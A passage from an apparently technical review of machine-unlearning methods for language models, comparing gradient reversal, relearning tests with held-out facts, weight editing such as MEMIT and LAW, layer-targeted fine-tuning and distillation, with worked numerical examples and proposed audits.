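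The transfer probe may also succeed where the within-set probe fails. The most likely reason is that training has made the average state of the forgotten cities the same for every country. Leaving out three French cities then shifts the average of the other 12 away from those three, so the within-set probe tends to get them wrong. Training didn't balance the retained cities this way, so the transfer probe doesn't have this problem.

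If RLCP works as Peng and colleagues describe, collapsing individual cities into a general "city" representation, the country and city probes should both fail at layer 20. The next step would be to run both probes on the token "Paris" in earlier layers. If both succeed there, later layers could still retrieve the country, and the collapse is confined to where the training probe was.

The last row of the table is the best result an unlearning method could achieve in this audit. Even then, an MLP layer could store France under a key that the unlearned model no longer produces, and no probe would find it.

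## Testing with fine-tuning: does the fact come back?

A relearning test can find facts that a probe misses, because briefly fine-tuning the unlearned model can restore access to a fact still stored in its weights. But fine-tuning can also teach the fact anew, so the result depends heavily on the fine-tuning data.

### How one small change can bring back many facts

Suppose a model's lower layers turn each city into a number *a*, which is 1 for French cities and −1 for German ones. A later layer multiplies *a* by a weight *b* that all cities share, and the probability of "France" is sigmoid(b · a). With b = 3, the model gives the right country a probability of 95%.

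Unlearning could set *b* to zero. The model would then give the right country a probability of 50% for every city, and a probe after the later layer would read zero. But the earlier layers would still compute every *a*. Fine-tuning on half of the cities for about 27 steps of size 0.1 would raise *b* to 1, which raises the right country's probability to 73% even for the cities not used in fine-tuning.

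Unlearning could instead leave *b* at 3 and set every *a* to zero. The answers and the late probe's readings would be the same as before. But fine-tuning on half the cities would have to rebuild *a* for each of those cities, and the other half would stay at 50%.

RLCP could produce either kind of model, because its reversed gradient reaches every layer up to the probe. If the probe fails mostly because of changes in layer 20, the model is closer to the first kind, and fine-tuning should bring the facts back easily.

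### Separating recovery from new learning

Fine-tuning a model on "Paris is located in France" and then asking it where Paris is can't show whether unlearning removed the fact, because a model that had never seen the fact would also answer correctly. Some researchers therefore count the training steps, expecting a fact that was only hidden to return sooner than a new one takes to learn. Deeb and Roger (2024) object in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that there is no reliable baseline for how many steps a new fact should take. Some unlearning methods also deliberately slow down fine-tuning, which can make a hidden fact look absent.

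The solution is to split the forget set. The researchers unlearn all of it, fine-tune the model on one part (the retraining facts), and test it on the rest (the held-out facts). The facts must be independent, so that nobody could work out a held-out fact from the retraining facts. If accuracy on the held-out facts rises after fine-tuning, the information must have come from the model's weights.

The design follows from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the correct answer, 1948, if the final weights would not be predictably different had the answer been 1949. Equivalently, the mutual information between the final weights and the answer is zero. This definition works only for facts that are practically impossible to guess, so it doesn't work for the link between Paris and France,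 which many other facts suggest.

Deeb and Roger used four data sets, three of which cover ordinary or invented facts:

| Data set | Content | How the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into ten subject areas with little overlap | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning before the test |

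Each run retrained Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, on 628 questions and tested it on 157 held-out ones. The model had unlearned the facts as plain sentences, but all the questions were multiple-choice with four options. This change of format guards against mistaking a method that suppresses only one way of asking for a method that removes the fact.

They tried RMU and two other unlearning methods. One, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The other trains the model on each of the wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by at most 5%.

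### How much came back

Deeb and Roger measured the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% with every method. Even when RMU was made strong enough to reduce accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep to 25%, the level of guessing, retraining still restored much of the accuracy on the forgotten dates.

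The recovery rate doesn't subtract lucky guesses, so it overstates recovery. If the original model scores 68% and the unlearned one 60%, the rate is 88%, but the unlearned model has recovered only 81% of the accuracy above chance. The effect is larger when the unlearned model's score is low. A model with no trace of the facts would score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 26% if the original scores 98%.

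#### A model that certainly still held the facts

Deeb and Roger also built a model much like the first one in the example above. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and trained the upper half to make the model forget some of the birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35% on those birthdays but was 82% on the ones it was meant to keep.

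The lower half of the model had not changed, so the information was still there. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back to 83%, about the same as on the birthdays the model was supposed to keep.

#### The correction

In the first version of the invented birthday data, a few names appeared more than once with different years of birth, and retraining recovered the forgotten years. A reviewer's question exposed the duplicates. With the corrected data, the recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but stayed high for RMU.

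A rate below 35% is close to what complete removal would give. Deeb and Roger retrained a control model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best held-out accuracy was 31.2%. That is a little above the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because they report the best result over several learning rates and passes through the data.

So the test doesn't always bring facts back, which makes it more credible when it does. But the same methods that appeared to remove the birthdays had failed on facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes to a model, which are easy to reverse. They had only one data set of this kind, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, *TOFU* and other benchmarks that teach a model invented facts shortly before unlearning may make a method look more reliable than it is.

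#### What a negative result leaves open

Held-out accuracy after retraining gives only a lower bound on what a model's weights still hold, because another attack might recover more. Suppose unlearning gave each city its own weight *b* and set every *b* to zero. Retraining on Lyon would restore only Lyon's *b*, so the model would still fail to name Paris's country even though its lower layers still computed it. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test could miss facts hidden separately from one another.

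Whether a fact comes back can also depend on the fine-tuning settings. Researchers tested one method designed to resist fine-tuning and recovered the information after searching a wider range of learning rates and training lengths. A relearning test with a single learning rate can therefore miss facts that another rate would bring back.

### Relearning after adversarial training

Of the methods with published relearning results, REPO and PARS are the most similar to RLCP. Both train a language model against probes that read its hidden states, and both resist relearning better than most of the methods compared with them. But neither set of results comes from a test with held-out facts and a control.

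#### REPO: ten toxic examples

Sepahvand and colleagues fine-tuned each detoxified model for three epochs on 10 toxic examples from the forget set and averaged the results of three runs. The table shows toxicity scores for GPT-2 medium, which scored 0.281 before any unlearning. DPO trains a model to prefer ordinary continuations to toxic ones. Circuit Breakers, like RMU, acts on hidden states.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the improvement lost |
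|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.116 | 0.169 | 32% |
| NPO | 0.143 | 0.202 | 43% |
| DPO | 0.144 | 0.200 | 41% |
| RMU | 0.215 | 0.253 | 58% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 0.438 | More than all of it |

After fine-tuning on toxic text, REPO had the lowest toxicity, but mostly because it started lower. Its score rose by 0.053, only slightly less than NPO's 0.059. The difference was clearer on prompts from another collection, where REPO's score rose from 0.206 to 0.294 and NPO's from 0.230 to 0.377. Fine-tuning on ordinary text instead barely changed either method's score.

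After fine-tuning on ten toxic examples, the Circuit Breakers model became much more toxic than the original model had been, so the fine-tuning evidently did more than restore what unlearning had hidden. Fine-tuning the original model on the same examples would show how much they taught, but Sepahvand and colleagues report no such run.

They also brought toxicity back without any fine-tuning. At each layer, they found the average direction in which unlearning had moved the hidden states and removed that direction while the model was running. This raised REPO's score on the second collection from 0.206 to 0.308 in GPT-2 medium, slightly more than fine-tuning did. In the larger Gemma 2B, REPO's score barely changed (0.215 to 0.217). The attack needs the original model for comparison, so it is more an auditing tool than a practical threat.

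These results concern toxicity, which can take many forms and can partly return. A model cannot partly relearn a phone number in the same way, so REPO's resistance may not carry over to facts.

#### PARS: news articles and invented authors

PARS adds an adversarial term to NPO, so comparing the two roughly shows what training against decoders contributes. Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. The table shows how closely the models reproduced news articles and how well they answered questions about the news. SimNPO is a simpler variant of NPO, and SAM is a training technique meant to stop small weight changes from undoing the forgetting.

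| Method | Articles, before | Articles, after | Questions, before | Questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | not tested | 63.7 | not tested |
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

PARS had the lowest scores on both measures after relearning, 35% and 10% below NPO with SAM, although the paper's text gives the differences as 61% and 19%.

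On the invented authors in *TOFU*, 75 steps of fine-tuning erased the advantage that the adversarial term had given PARS over NPO. PARS's score rose from 13.0 to 20.4 and NPO's from 18.6 to 20.4. The original model had scored 26.7.

After fine-tuning, the SimNPO model scored 78.9 on the articles, while the original model scored only 56.3. A model can't recover more than it had, so the fine-tuning must have taught it some of the wording, and may have done so for every method in the table. Reisizadeh and colleagues scored the models on the whole forget set, which includes the articles they had just used for fine-tuning, and they did not fine-tune the original model for the same 75 steps.

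The low score for PARS therefore shows that the articles were harder to relearn, which is useful in itself. The score could also mean that less of the articles was left in the weights. But PARS also trains the model to make every word of the forget texts hard to read from its hidden states, so fine-tuning has more to undo before the model can relearn them.

### Why forgotten facts return

Recent work offers several explanations for why facts come back, and most of them concern how unlearning changes the weights.

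#### Shallow changes and general damage

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call forgetting reversible if brief fine-tuning returns performance to roughly its original level, and irreversible if it doesn't. They add that irreversible forgetting should affect only the forget set, because otherwise the model has broken down.

Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, received 100 unlearning requests, one after another. With gradient ascent at a low learning rate, the share of words it predicted correctly in the forget set fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, but fine-tuning on the forgotten texts raised it to 80.0%. With a learning rate six times as high, accuracy on the forget set fell to zero and recovered only to 2.1% after fine-tuning. Accuracy on the retain set also fell to zero in that run and recovered only to 1.8%, so the forgetting was permanent because the model was ruined.

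Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the changes spread. A small change near the output can ruin a model's predictions while leaving most hidden states almost as they were, and another small change can repair the predictions. Damage lasts when large changes build up across many layers. Fine-tuning on retained or even unrelated text restored the structure of the hidden states about as well as fine-tuning on the forgotten texts did.

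This doesn't mean that specific facts came back each time. The texts were scientific abstracts and computer code, and predicting the next word in them takes mostly general skill. A model that regains that skill will score well on them whether or not it remembers any particular abstract.

#### Changes in the directions that matter most

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, recorded the MLP outputs of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and ranked directions by how much the outputs varied along them. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

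Unlearning mostly changed the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Changes in the minor directions proved more lasting. Their simplified theory gives the share of a change that fine-tuning reverses as approximately

share reversed = 1 − exp(−c · variance · steps)

where *c* is a constant. Suppose that fine-tuning has reversed 90% of the change in a direction with a variance of 100. In the same number of steps, it reverses only about 2% of the change in a direction with a variance of 1.

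Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant directions from the hidden activity before computing the unlearning loss. They tested this minor-component method with the split-facts design on the Years data, where the original model scored 68.4%. They also used CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradient.

| Unlearning method | Held-out accuracy before retraining | After retraining |
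|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| RMU with minor components | 30.8% | 54.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% |
| RMU with both | 31.7% | 33.7% |

Most of the improvement came from CIR. With both techniques, retraining brought back very little, even though the model had learned these dates in pretraining. This is much better than any result Deeb and Roger found for such facts, but accuracy on general exam questions fell from 65.1% to 57.2%. Applying both techniques to another unlearning loss kept general accuracy at 63.8%, and held-out accuracy after retraining was 30.9%.

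It is less clear whether the dates had left the weights. According to the theory's formula, minor directions also recover, but much more slowly. Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited retraining would not reliably restore these directions, because the gradients from different examples cancel out along them. Both arguments explain only why this kind of fine-tuning fails to recover the information, so another attack might succeed.

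The theory suggests that fine-tuning may easily undo RLCP's unlearning. A linear probe that starts from random weights first learns the directions in which the hidden states of different cities differ most. RLCP gives its probe few updates, so the reversed gradient probably acts mainly on these directions, where fine-tuning reverses changes most easily.

#### The form of the weight update

The optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a change of weights, can also affect which directions unlearning reaches. AdamW, a common version of Adam, scales the step for each weight separately. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, treat each weight matrix as a whole instead. Suppose the gradient for a small matrix is

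5.05  4.95
4.95  5.05

This gradient is 100 times as strong in the direction where both inputs rise together as in the direction where one rises and the other falls. Without its running averages, AdamW keeps only the sign of each entry. All four entries are positive, so every weight changes by the same amount, and the weaker direction doesn't change. The spectral update gives both directions the same strength. In this example, it changes only the two weights on the diagonal.

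Choi and colleagues report that models recover less forgotten knowledge under relearning when spectral updates are used. That would fit the account of minor components, since an ordinary update can miss weaker directions entirely. The benefits on other measures varied. With NPO and a 1-billion-weight model on *TOFU*, the best spectral optimiser raised a combined score for forgetting, privacy and utility from 0.54 to 0.67 on the smaller forget set, but the score stayed at 0.69 on the larger one.

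An engineer could try this in RLCP without changing its losses. The update would spread the reversed gradient more evenly over the directions it contains, but it couldn't make a linear probe detect a signal orthogonal to the probe's weights.

#### Shared wording

Unlearning may also suppress the form of an answer more than its content. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a Llama 2 model forget 10 of *TOFU*'s invented authors. They then tested questions that give an author's place and date of birth and ask for the full name. Before the test, they fine-tuned the model on one of two sets:

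- other questions about the same authors, such as where "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" was born
- questions in the same form about different authors, such as the full name of an author born in Taipei

The second set contained none of the forgotten names, yet it brought back more of them than the first set, which contained them in full. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, fine-tuning on the first set recovered nothing even with many updates, while fine-tuning on the second recovered names after only a few.

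Yoon and colleagues traced the effect to the answers' shared opening, "The full name of the author is". Unlearning raised the loss on this opening more than on the names. Fine-tuning on other authors made the opening likely again, and the names came back too. The shared opening corresponds to *b* in the example at the start of this section.

Rewording the questions before unlearning largely prevented this. With varied wordings, the model had to suppress the names themselves, and after 50 unlearning steps fine-tuning no longer brought them back. The model also kept more of its other abilities.

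This matters for RLCP if all 15 prompts have the same wording. The model could reach 0% recall by learning not to name a country after "is located in". Fine-tuning on "Tokyo is located in Japan" might then bring back the fact about Paris, even if Tokyo was never in the forget set.

Yoon and colleagues also found that how recovery is measured explains most of the apparent advantage of fine-tuning on text closer to the forgotten topic. The earlier benchmark that reported this advantage used fine-tuning sets of different sizes, so some models received more updates than others, and recovery rose and fell during training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of updates and took the best score during training, most of the difference disappeared. For Harry Potter trivia, even Latin filler text brought back about as much as passages about the books.

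### The test RLCP still needs

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a relearning test of RLCP. The reported 0% recall and chance-level probe accuracy don't rule out that a few training steps would bring the facts back.

#### A first test with the original fifteen facts

A simple test that needs no new data is to fine-tune the RLCP model on 14 of the facts, ask for the fifteenth, and repeat this until each fact has been held out once. If each city is in a different country, the 14 sentences used when Paris is held out don't mention France, so the model can't learn from them where Paris is. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the weights still held the fact.

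A wrong answer would be weaker evidence than a right one, because the model may only learn to choose among the 14 countries it has just seen. The original model should therefore go through the same fine-tuning. If it also stops answering "France", the test is too harsh. Comparing the probability of "France" after the Paris prompt with its probability after prompts about other cities would be more sensitive than scoring answers as right or wrong.

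#### A larger test with a control

The larger set of cities proposed for the probe audit, with 150 to forget across ten countries, would allow a proper split between training and test cities. One could retrain the model on 12 forgotten cities per country and test it on the other three, doing this five times with different test cities so that each city is held out once. With 150 held-out answers, chance variation in the score is at most about eight percentage points either way.

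Several cities now share each country, so fine-tuning can teach the model to use clues in their names. A control model that never knew the held-out cities shows how accurate guesses from such clues can be. For invented cities, the audit's copy that learned only the retained half can serve as the control. But the birthday results suggest that invented facts can be unusually easy to remove, so real cities need testing too. For those, small towns whose countries the original model can't identify can serve as a partial control. If fine-tuning raises accuracy on those towns too, the model is guessing from the names.

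With a control, the share of knowledge recovered is

(unlearned − control) / (original − control)

where all three are held-out accuracies after the same fine-tuning. If they are 70%, 15% and 90%, the unlearned model has recovered 73% of what unlearning was supposed to remove.

#### Four kinds of fine-tuning data

Different data would help to show what had kept the facts hidden. Each set should get the same number of updates.

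| Fine-tuning data | What the return of held-out cities would suggest |
|---|---|
| Other forgotten cities with their countries | Unlearning blocked something that the forgotten facts share |
| Retained cities in the same wording | Unlearning suppressed the response to that wording |
| Sentences about the held-out cities that give no clue to the country | The model had lost track of which city the prompt names |
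| Unrelated text | The forgetting is so shallow that ordinary further training could undo it |

A second comparison would fine-tune only layers 21 to 24 and freeze everything else, including the matrix the model uses for both input and output tokens. If the facts about held-out cities return, the frozen layers must still be computing those cities' countries. That would be the clearest sign that RLCP had hidden the facts from its probe but left the early steps of recall in place.

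It would also help to test a model trained with RLCP but without the probe loss. If its facts come back just as easily, gradient reversal did not make the forgetting more durable.

#### Learning curves

Testing only at the end of fine-tuning could miss a brief recovery, so the test should record accuracy after every update and at several learning rates. But choosing the best point on a noisy curve inflates the score, so the original and control models need the same search.

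If accuracy on the held-out cities rises together with accuracy on the retraining cities, one shared change is bringing the facts back. If accuracy rises only on the retraining cities, the model may be learning those facts from scratch, or each fact may be hidden separately.

One could distinguish these two cases by teaching copies of the unlearned model different answers for the same city. One copy trains on "Paris is located in France", another on "Paris is located in Japan", and so on for all ten countries. A model with no trace of the answer should learn all ten equally fast. If it consistently learns the true countries faster, something in its weights still favours them. For Paris, that could be its knowledge of the French language or the Eiffel Tower. The result is easier to interpret with invented cities, because the model knows nothing else about them.

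## Other ways of removing a fact, and whether they hold better

Nobody has shown that gradient reversal removes a fact from a model's weights, so the alternatives are worth considering for anyone who needs removal. Editing the weights directly takes little compute but seems mostly to hide facts. Training a new network to imitate an unlearned one does better in relearning tests, but it can take most of the compute that retraining would.

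### Editing the weights that hold the association

MEMIT extends ROME, the method that rewrites a single MLP layer, to thousands of facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, again treat the layer's weights as a memory that returns a value for each key. They compute the change to the weights with a formula:

Δ = R · K₁ᵀ · (C₀ + K₁ · K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the keys of the chosen facts. R is the difference between the values these keys should return and the values they return now. C₀, estimated from ordinary text, measures how strongly other keys use each direction.

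Suppose keys have two coordinates, and C₀ is 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so other facts hardly use the second. If the key for Paris is (1, 1), the formula puts a weight of 0.009 on the first coordinate and 0.901 on the second. The output for Paris then moves by 91% of the intended change, while the output for another key, (1, 0), moves by 0.9% of it.

MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. After a run of 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the prompts and 89.7% of reworded ones, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. Such a run takes about nine hours, according to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024). Edits made one after another do more harm. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J's answers about neighbouring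 facts steadily worsen as single MEMIT edits accumulate, which matters if deletion requests arrive over months.

#### From inserting facts to washing them out

MEMIT was built to insert facts, so deleting one means putting something else in its place. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, used the marker that ends a text: after "Paris is located in", the model should simply stop. They then developed a method, LAW, that needs no replacement. It looks for a change to the weights that disturbs the layer's output for the unwanted facts as much as possible, while limiting the disturbance to everything else:

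maximise ‖Δ · K_w‖²  subject to  ‖Δ · K‖² ≤ β · ‖K‖²

K_w holds the keys of the unwanted facts, K holds all keys, and β sets the limit. The table shows how many facts GPT-2 XL answered correctly at first and what share of them it still answered correctly afterwards.

| Facts | Known at first | After MEMIT | After LAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering set (zsRE) | 1,212 | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| CounterFact | 3,680 | 19.3% | 10.9% |
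| Wikipedia | 26,896 | 29.7% | 19.3% |

LAW removes more facts than MEMIT, but about 5,200 of the Wikipedia facts remain. On that set, LAW also lowered average accuracy on three tests of language understanding and reasoning from 51.1% to 48.3%, while MEMIT lowered it to 50.3%. The GPT-J results are harder to use because one table reports 0% of the question-answering facts left and another reports 4.5% for what appears to be the same model.

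All these figures measure the model's output. LAW's objective rewards any large disturbance, so the old value can remain in the weights even when the output changes. The exact optimum of this objective adds the same vector, in different amounts, to the output for every unwanted fact, because a single direction of the keys gives the best ratio of wanted to unwanted disturbance. Fine-tuning on a few of the facts could then cancel that vector for all of them. Wang and colleagues start the search from MEMIT's update, which probably keeps the search away from this solution. From a random start, LAW left 88% of the question-answering facts in place.

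#### Undoing an edit

An edited layer consists of its original weights plus a correction, so anyone who can estimate the correction can subtract it. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) does roughly this by shrinking some of the strongest components of the edited weight matrix. It reversed chosen edits while largely preserving the others. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) found that MEMIT's edits are harder to undo than ROME's, and recovering all the original answers remains difficult. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) tries to recover the original facts through the prompt alone. If any of these attacks recovers a fact, the edit had only suppressed it.

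The tiny model that Rupa and Andy edited with MEMIT shows the same gap when its internals are probed. Recall fell to 0.000084, but the probe still scored 100%. The edit also raised perplexity on other text from 1.40 to 1.90.

They then deleted the directions that the probe used at every layer. After they had deleted 30 directions, the probe's score fell to 65.6%, about the same as its score on a model that had never memorised the strings. By then perplexity was 8.67, so the model had lost much of its ability to predict ordinary text.

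Neither team fine-tuned a model edited with MEMIT to see whether the facts came back, but the probe result and the successful reversals are reason enough not to rely on MEMIT for removal. MEMIT is probably a better choice than gradient reversal for correcting an outdated fact, where it doesn't matter if the old answer survives somewhere in the weights.

### Training only the layers that look up the fact

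Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, used ordinary fine-tuning but restricted it to the MLP layers that enrich the subject's representation. Their main test used athletes and their sports. They fitted a probe for the sport at every layer and chose the layers where its accuracy rose quickly (2 to 7 in Gemma-7B, and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B). They trained only the MLPs in those layers to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 of the athletes. Other losses preserved the model's knowledge of the remaining athletes and its performance on general text.

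For comparison, Guo and colleagues trained the same number of weights in parts of the model chosen by causal tracing. In Gemma-7B, these were mostly later MLP layers. They argue that such layers extract an answer the model has already looked up, so changing them leaves the fact accessible by any other route.

A separate experiment, in which the models had to forget the sport of every basketball player, supports this. The table shows how often the models still gave the right sport.

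| Weights trained | Same wording | Multiple choice | General exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Parts chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Guessing among four sports gives 25%, so training the whole model also brought the multiple-choice score down to chance, while causal tracing clearly did worst.

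#### What came back under relearning

Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half, the split-facts design that Deeb and Roger used. Retraining restored up to 63% of the held-out answers in models edited in the parts chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% in models edited in the fact-lookup layers.

This is the best relearning result for a low-compute method that targets individual facts. However, training the whole model, all MLPs or randomly chosen parts came close to the fact-lookup result, so the experiment is stronger evidence that causal tracing is a poor way to choose which parts to train than that fact lookup is a good one. The experiment also had no control model that had never been trained on facts about the athletes.

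The other problem is that a low score can mean that the false answer a model has learned is hard to dislodge, whether or not the true one is still in the weights. If the figures are plain accuracies, as they seem to be, 20% is below the 33% expected from guessing among three sports, so the models were evidently still naming the wrong sports they had just learned.

Two other tests were uninformative. When the model had to forget every basketball player, retraining recovered 100% with any choice of layers, because a model can infer the answer for one player from the others. On CounterFact, whose facts have little in common, retraining recovered at most 7% with any choice of layers, and Guo and colleagues concluded that the test was too weak.

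#### What the probes found

Guo and colleagues also fitted probes on the athletes whose sport the model should keep, then applied them to the athletes whose sport had been edited. After edits guided by causal tracing, the probes still recovered the true sport almost perfectly from the early layers. After edits to the fact-lookup layers, they recovered it least often, and from deeper layers they predicted the false sport instead. In Gemma-2-9B, however, training the whole model worked about as well.

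A probe that reliably reads the false sport still reveals a little, since the true sport must be one of the other two.

The method takes little compute, with 50 updates for most tasks, but it also requires finding the layers. Probes can find these layers for cities because the answers fall into a limited number of countries. For facts without such categories, Guo and colleagues had to trace which MLPs feed the components that produce the answer.

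An engineer could also combine this idea with gradient reversal by keeping the probe at layer 20 and letting its reversed gradient change only the early MLPs. Layer 20 could then no longer learn to cancel the signal just before it reaches the probe. In Qwen models, the reversed gradient might also have to change the early attention layers. Nobody seems to have tried this.

### Distilling the unlearned model into a new network

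Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) use it to leave behind knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but no longer appears in its outputs. They first apply an ordinary unlearning method, then train a student, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned model. The student never receives the teacher's weights, so it can learn the unwanted knowledge only if the teacher's outputs reveal it.

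They first showed why the student's starting point matters. One small model had learned English and Korean, and a reference model had learned only English. They trained two students, a copy of the bilingual model and a network with random weights, to match the reference's outputs. Both students' output probabilities became almost identical to the reference's.

Then they fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps at ten learning rates and recorded the best result at each point. The student that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights was about as slow as the reference. The same happened with models meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

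This comparison avoids Deeb and Roger's objection to counting training steps, because the reference shows how fast a model learns when it really starts from nothing.

In practice no such reference model exists, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with models unlearned by three standard methods. Distilling these models into a randomly initialized network slowed relearning in every case, sometimes almost to the reference model's pace. The result was weakest for arithmetic with RMU, which had produced a poor teacher. That teacher still solved 6.8% of the problems it was meant to forget and only 62% of those it was meant to keep, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best teacher.

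#### Resetting the network part of the way

Training a student from random weights takes about as many steps as the original training did. To save compute, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO. Each weight θ becomes

(1 − α) · θ + α · β · N

where N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus a little noise. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the student starts from scratch.

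More damage made relearning slower but meant repair took more training. At α = 0.6, repair took about 35% of the original training data for the language models and 20% for arithmetic. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on filtered data with 60 to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

The results were weaker on a normal pretrained model. Lee and colleagues tried to remove dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking from Gemma-2-2B, which had been trained on 2 trillion tokens. They had the resources to distil on only 300 million, or 0.015% of that. With α = 0.25, accuracy on general exam questions fell from 55% to 49%, and the overall trade-off was no better than that of rival methods. With α = 0.6, accuracy stayed at 25%, the level of guessing. If Gemma needed the same share of its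 training data as the small language models did, repair at that setting would take about 700 billion tokens, over 2,000 times as many as Lee and colleagues used.

#### Would it work for a fact?

These experiments removed broad abilities. A single fact should be easier to remove in one respect, since the student loses little by never learning it. But the teacher must not reveal the fact in any context in the distillation data. If the teacher no longer completes "Paris is located in" with "France" but still predicts "French" after "Paris, the capital of the", the student will learn the link from the second context. The student can also learn the fact from a small preference, for example if the teacher gives "France" a probability of only 0.001 but every other country 0.0001.

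A model trained with RLCP would therefore be a doubtful teacher, because Peng and colleagues tested the method on prompts about 15 cities and tested nothing else about those cities. RLCP's distinctive feature, hiding the fact from a probe at layer 20, would add little here, because a student with random weights does not inherit the teacher's hidden states. It helps only if it also changes the teacher's outputs. Someone who can pay for distillation needs a teacher that does not output the fact however the prompt is worded, and plain output-based unlearning with varied prompts might provide one.

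### When a model behaves as if it never knew

Rupa and Andy's imitation experiment was a small version of this one, except that the student was the memorising model and kept its old weights. The teacher had trained on the same openings, but with a newly sampled continuation each time, so it had no fixed string to memorise.

This student's output passes the retrained-model test, and its perplexity on other text hardly changed. Yet the probe still scored 92.2% on it, compared with 66.1% at the teacher's best layer. At one layer, the probe scored 92.2% on the student and 58.9% on the teacher.

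The probe predicts whether the model once memorised a text, not what the text said. A score of 92.2% could mean that the strings are still in the weights but the output layers have stopped using them. It could also mean that the student's hidden states still mark these openings as familiar, although the continuations are gone. No score on this task can distinguish between the two explanations. Rupa and Andy did not include the student in their relearning test.

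In Lee and colleagues' first experiment, the student also kept its old weights and matched a model that had never learned the unwanted material. It relearned that material much faster than the model it imitated, so what the old weights retained helped it regain the ability. This makes the worrying explanation more likely for Rupa and Andy's student but doesn't prove it, because Korean is not a memorised string. Distilling Rupa and Andy's teacher into a network with random weights would be a good check. If the probe then scored about 66%, the extra 26 points must have come from the old weights.

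The extra points distinguish the model from one that never saw the text. They don't prove that anyone can extract the text, but they are a good reason to run a relearning test before claiming that nobody can.

In a related one-secret model, Rupa and Andy found that only setting the input vectors of the secret's tokens to zero brought both recall and the probe's accuracy to chance. Doing this for the Paris fact would stop the model from reading the word "France" in any sentence.

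### Retraining, and keeping facts out of the weights

Retraining without the data remains the reference point, but it requires a full training run and a search for every relevant document. That search is feasible for a phone number that appears on three web pages, but not for the fact that Paris is in France, because much of the remaining text would still imply it.

Facts that someone may later want to delete are better kept out of the training data. A company can store customer records in a database and have its system look up the relevant one for each question and add it to the prompt. Deleting a record then removes the fact, provided no copy survives in backups or logs and nobody has fine-tuned the model on old conversations. Each question requires an extra search and a longer prompt, and the model can't use a fact that the search fails to find. Peng and colleagues want a similar division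 of labour but start from a model that has already learned the facts.

### Choosing a method

Gradient reversal is reasonable to try when the aim is to stop a particular kind of probe from decoding a fact at a particular layer. It is a poor choice for someone about to publish a model's weights, because anyone could then fit other probes or fine-tune the model. For removing a few facts on a small budget, there is better evidence for training the fact-lookup layers. If the removal has to withstand fine-tuning, distillation into a new or heavily reset network is the strongest option short of retraining.

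An average can hide failures with any method. Cheng, Chen and colleagues point out in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* that the same procedure reliably erases some items while others persist, and link the difference to the internal pathways that produce each answer. Someone who has promised to delete one person's address therefore has to test whether that particular address is gone.

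| Method | Evidence on what remains | Does it come back under fine-tuning? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
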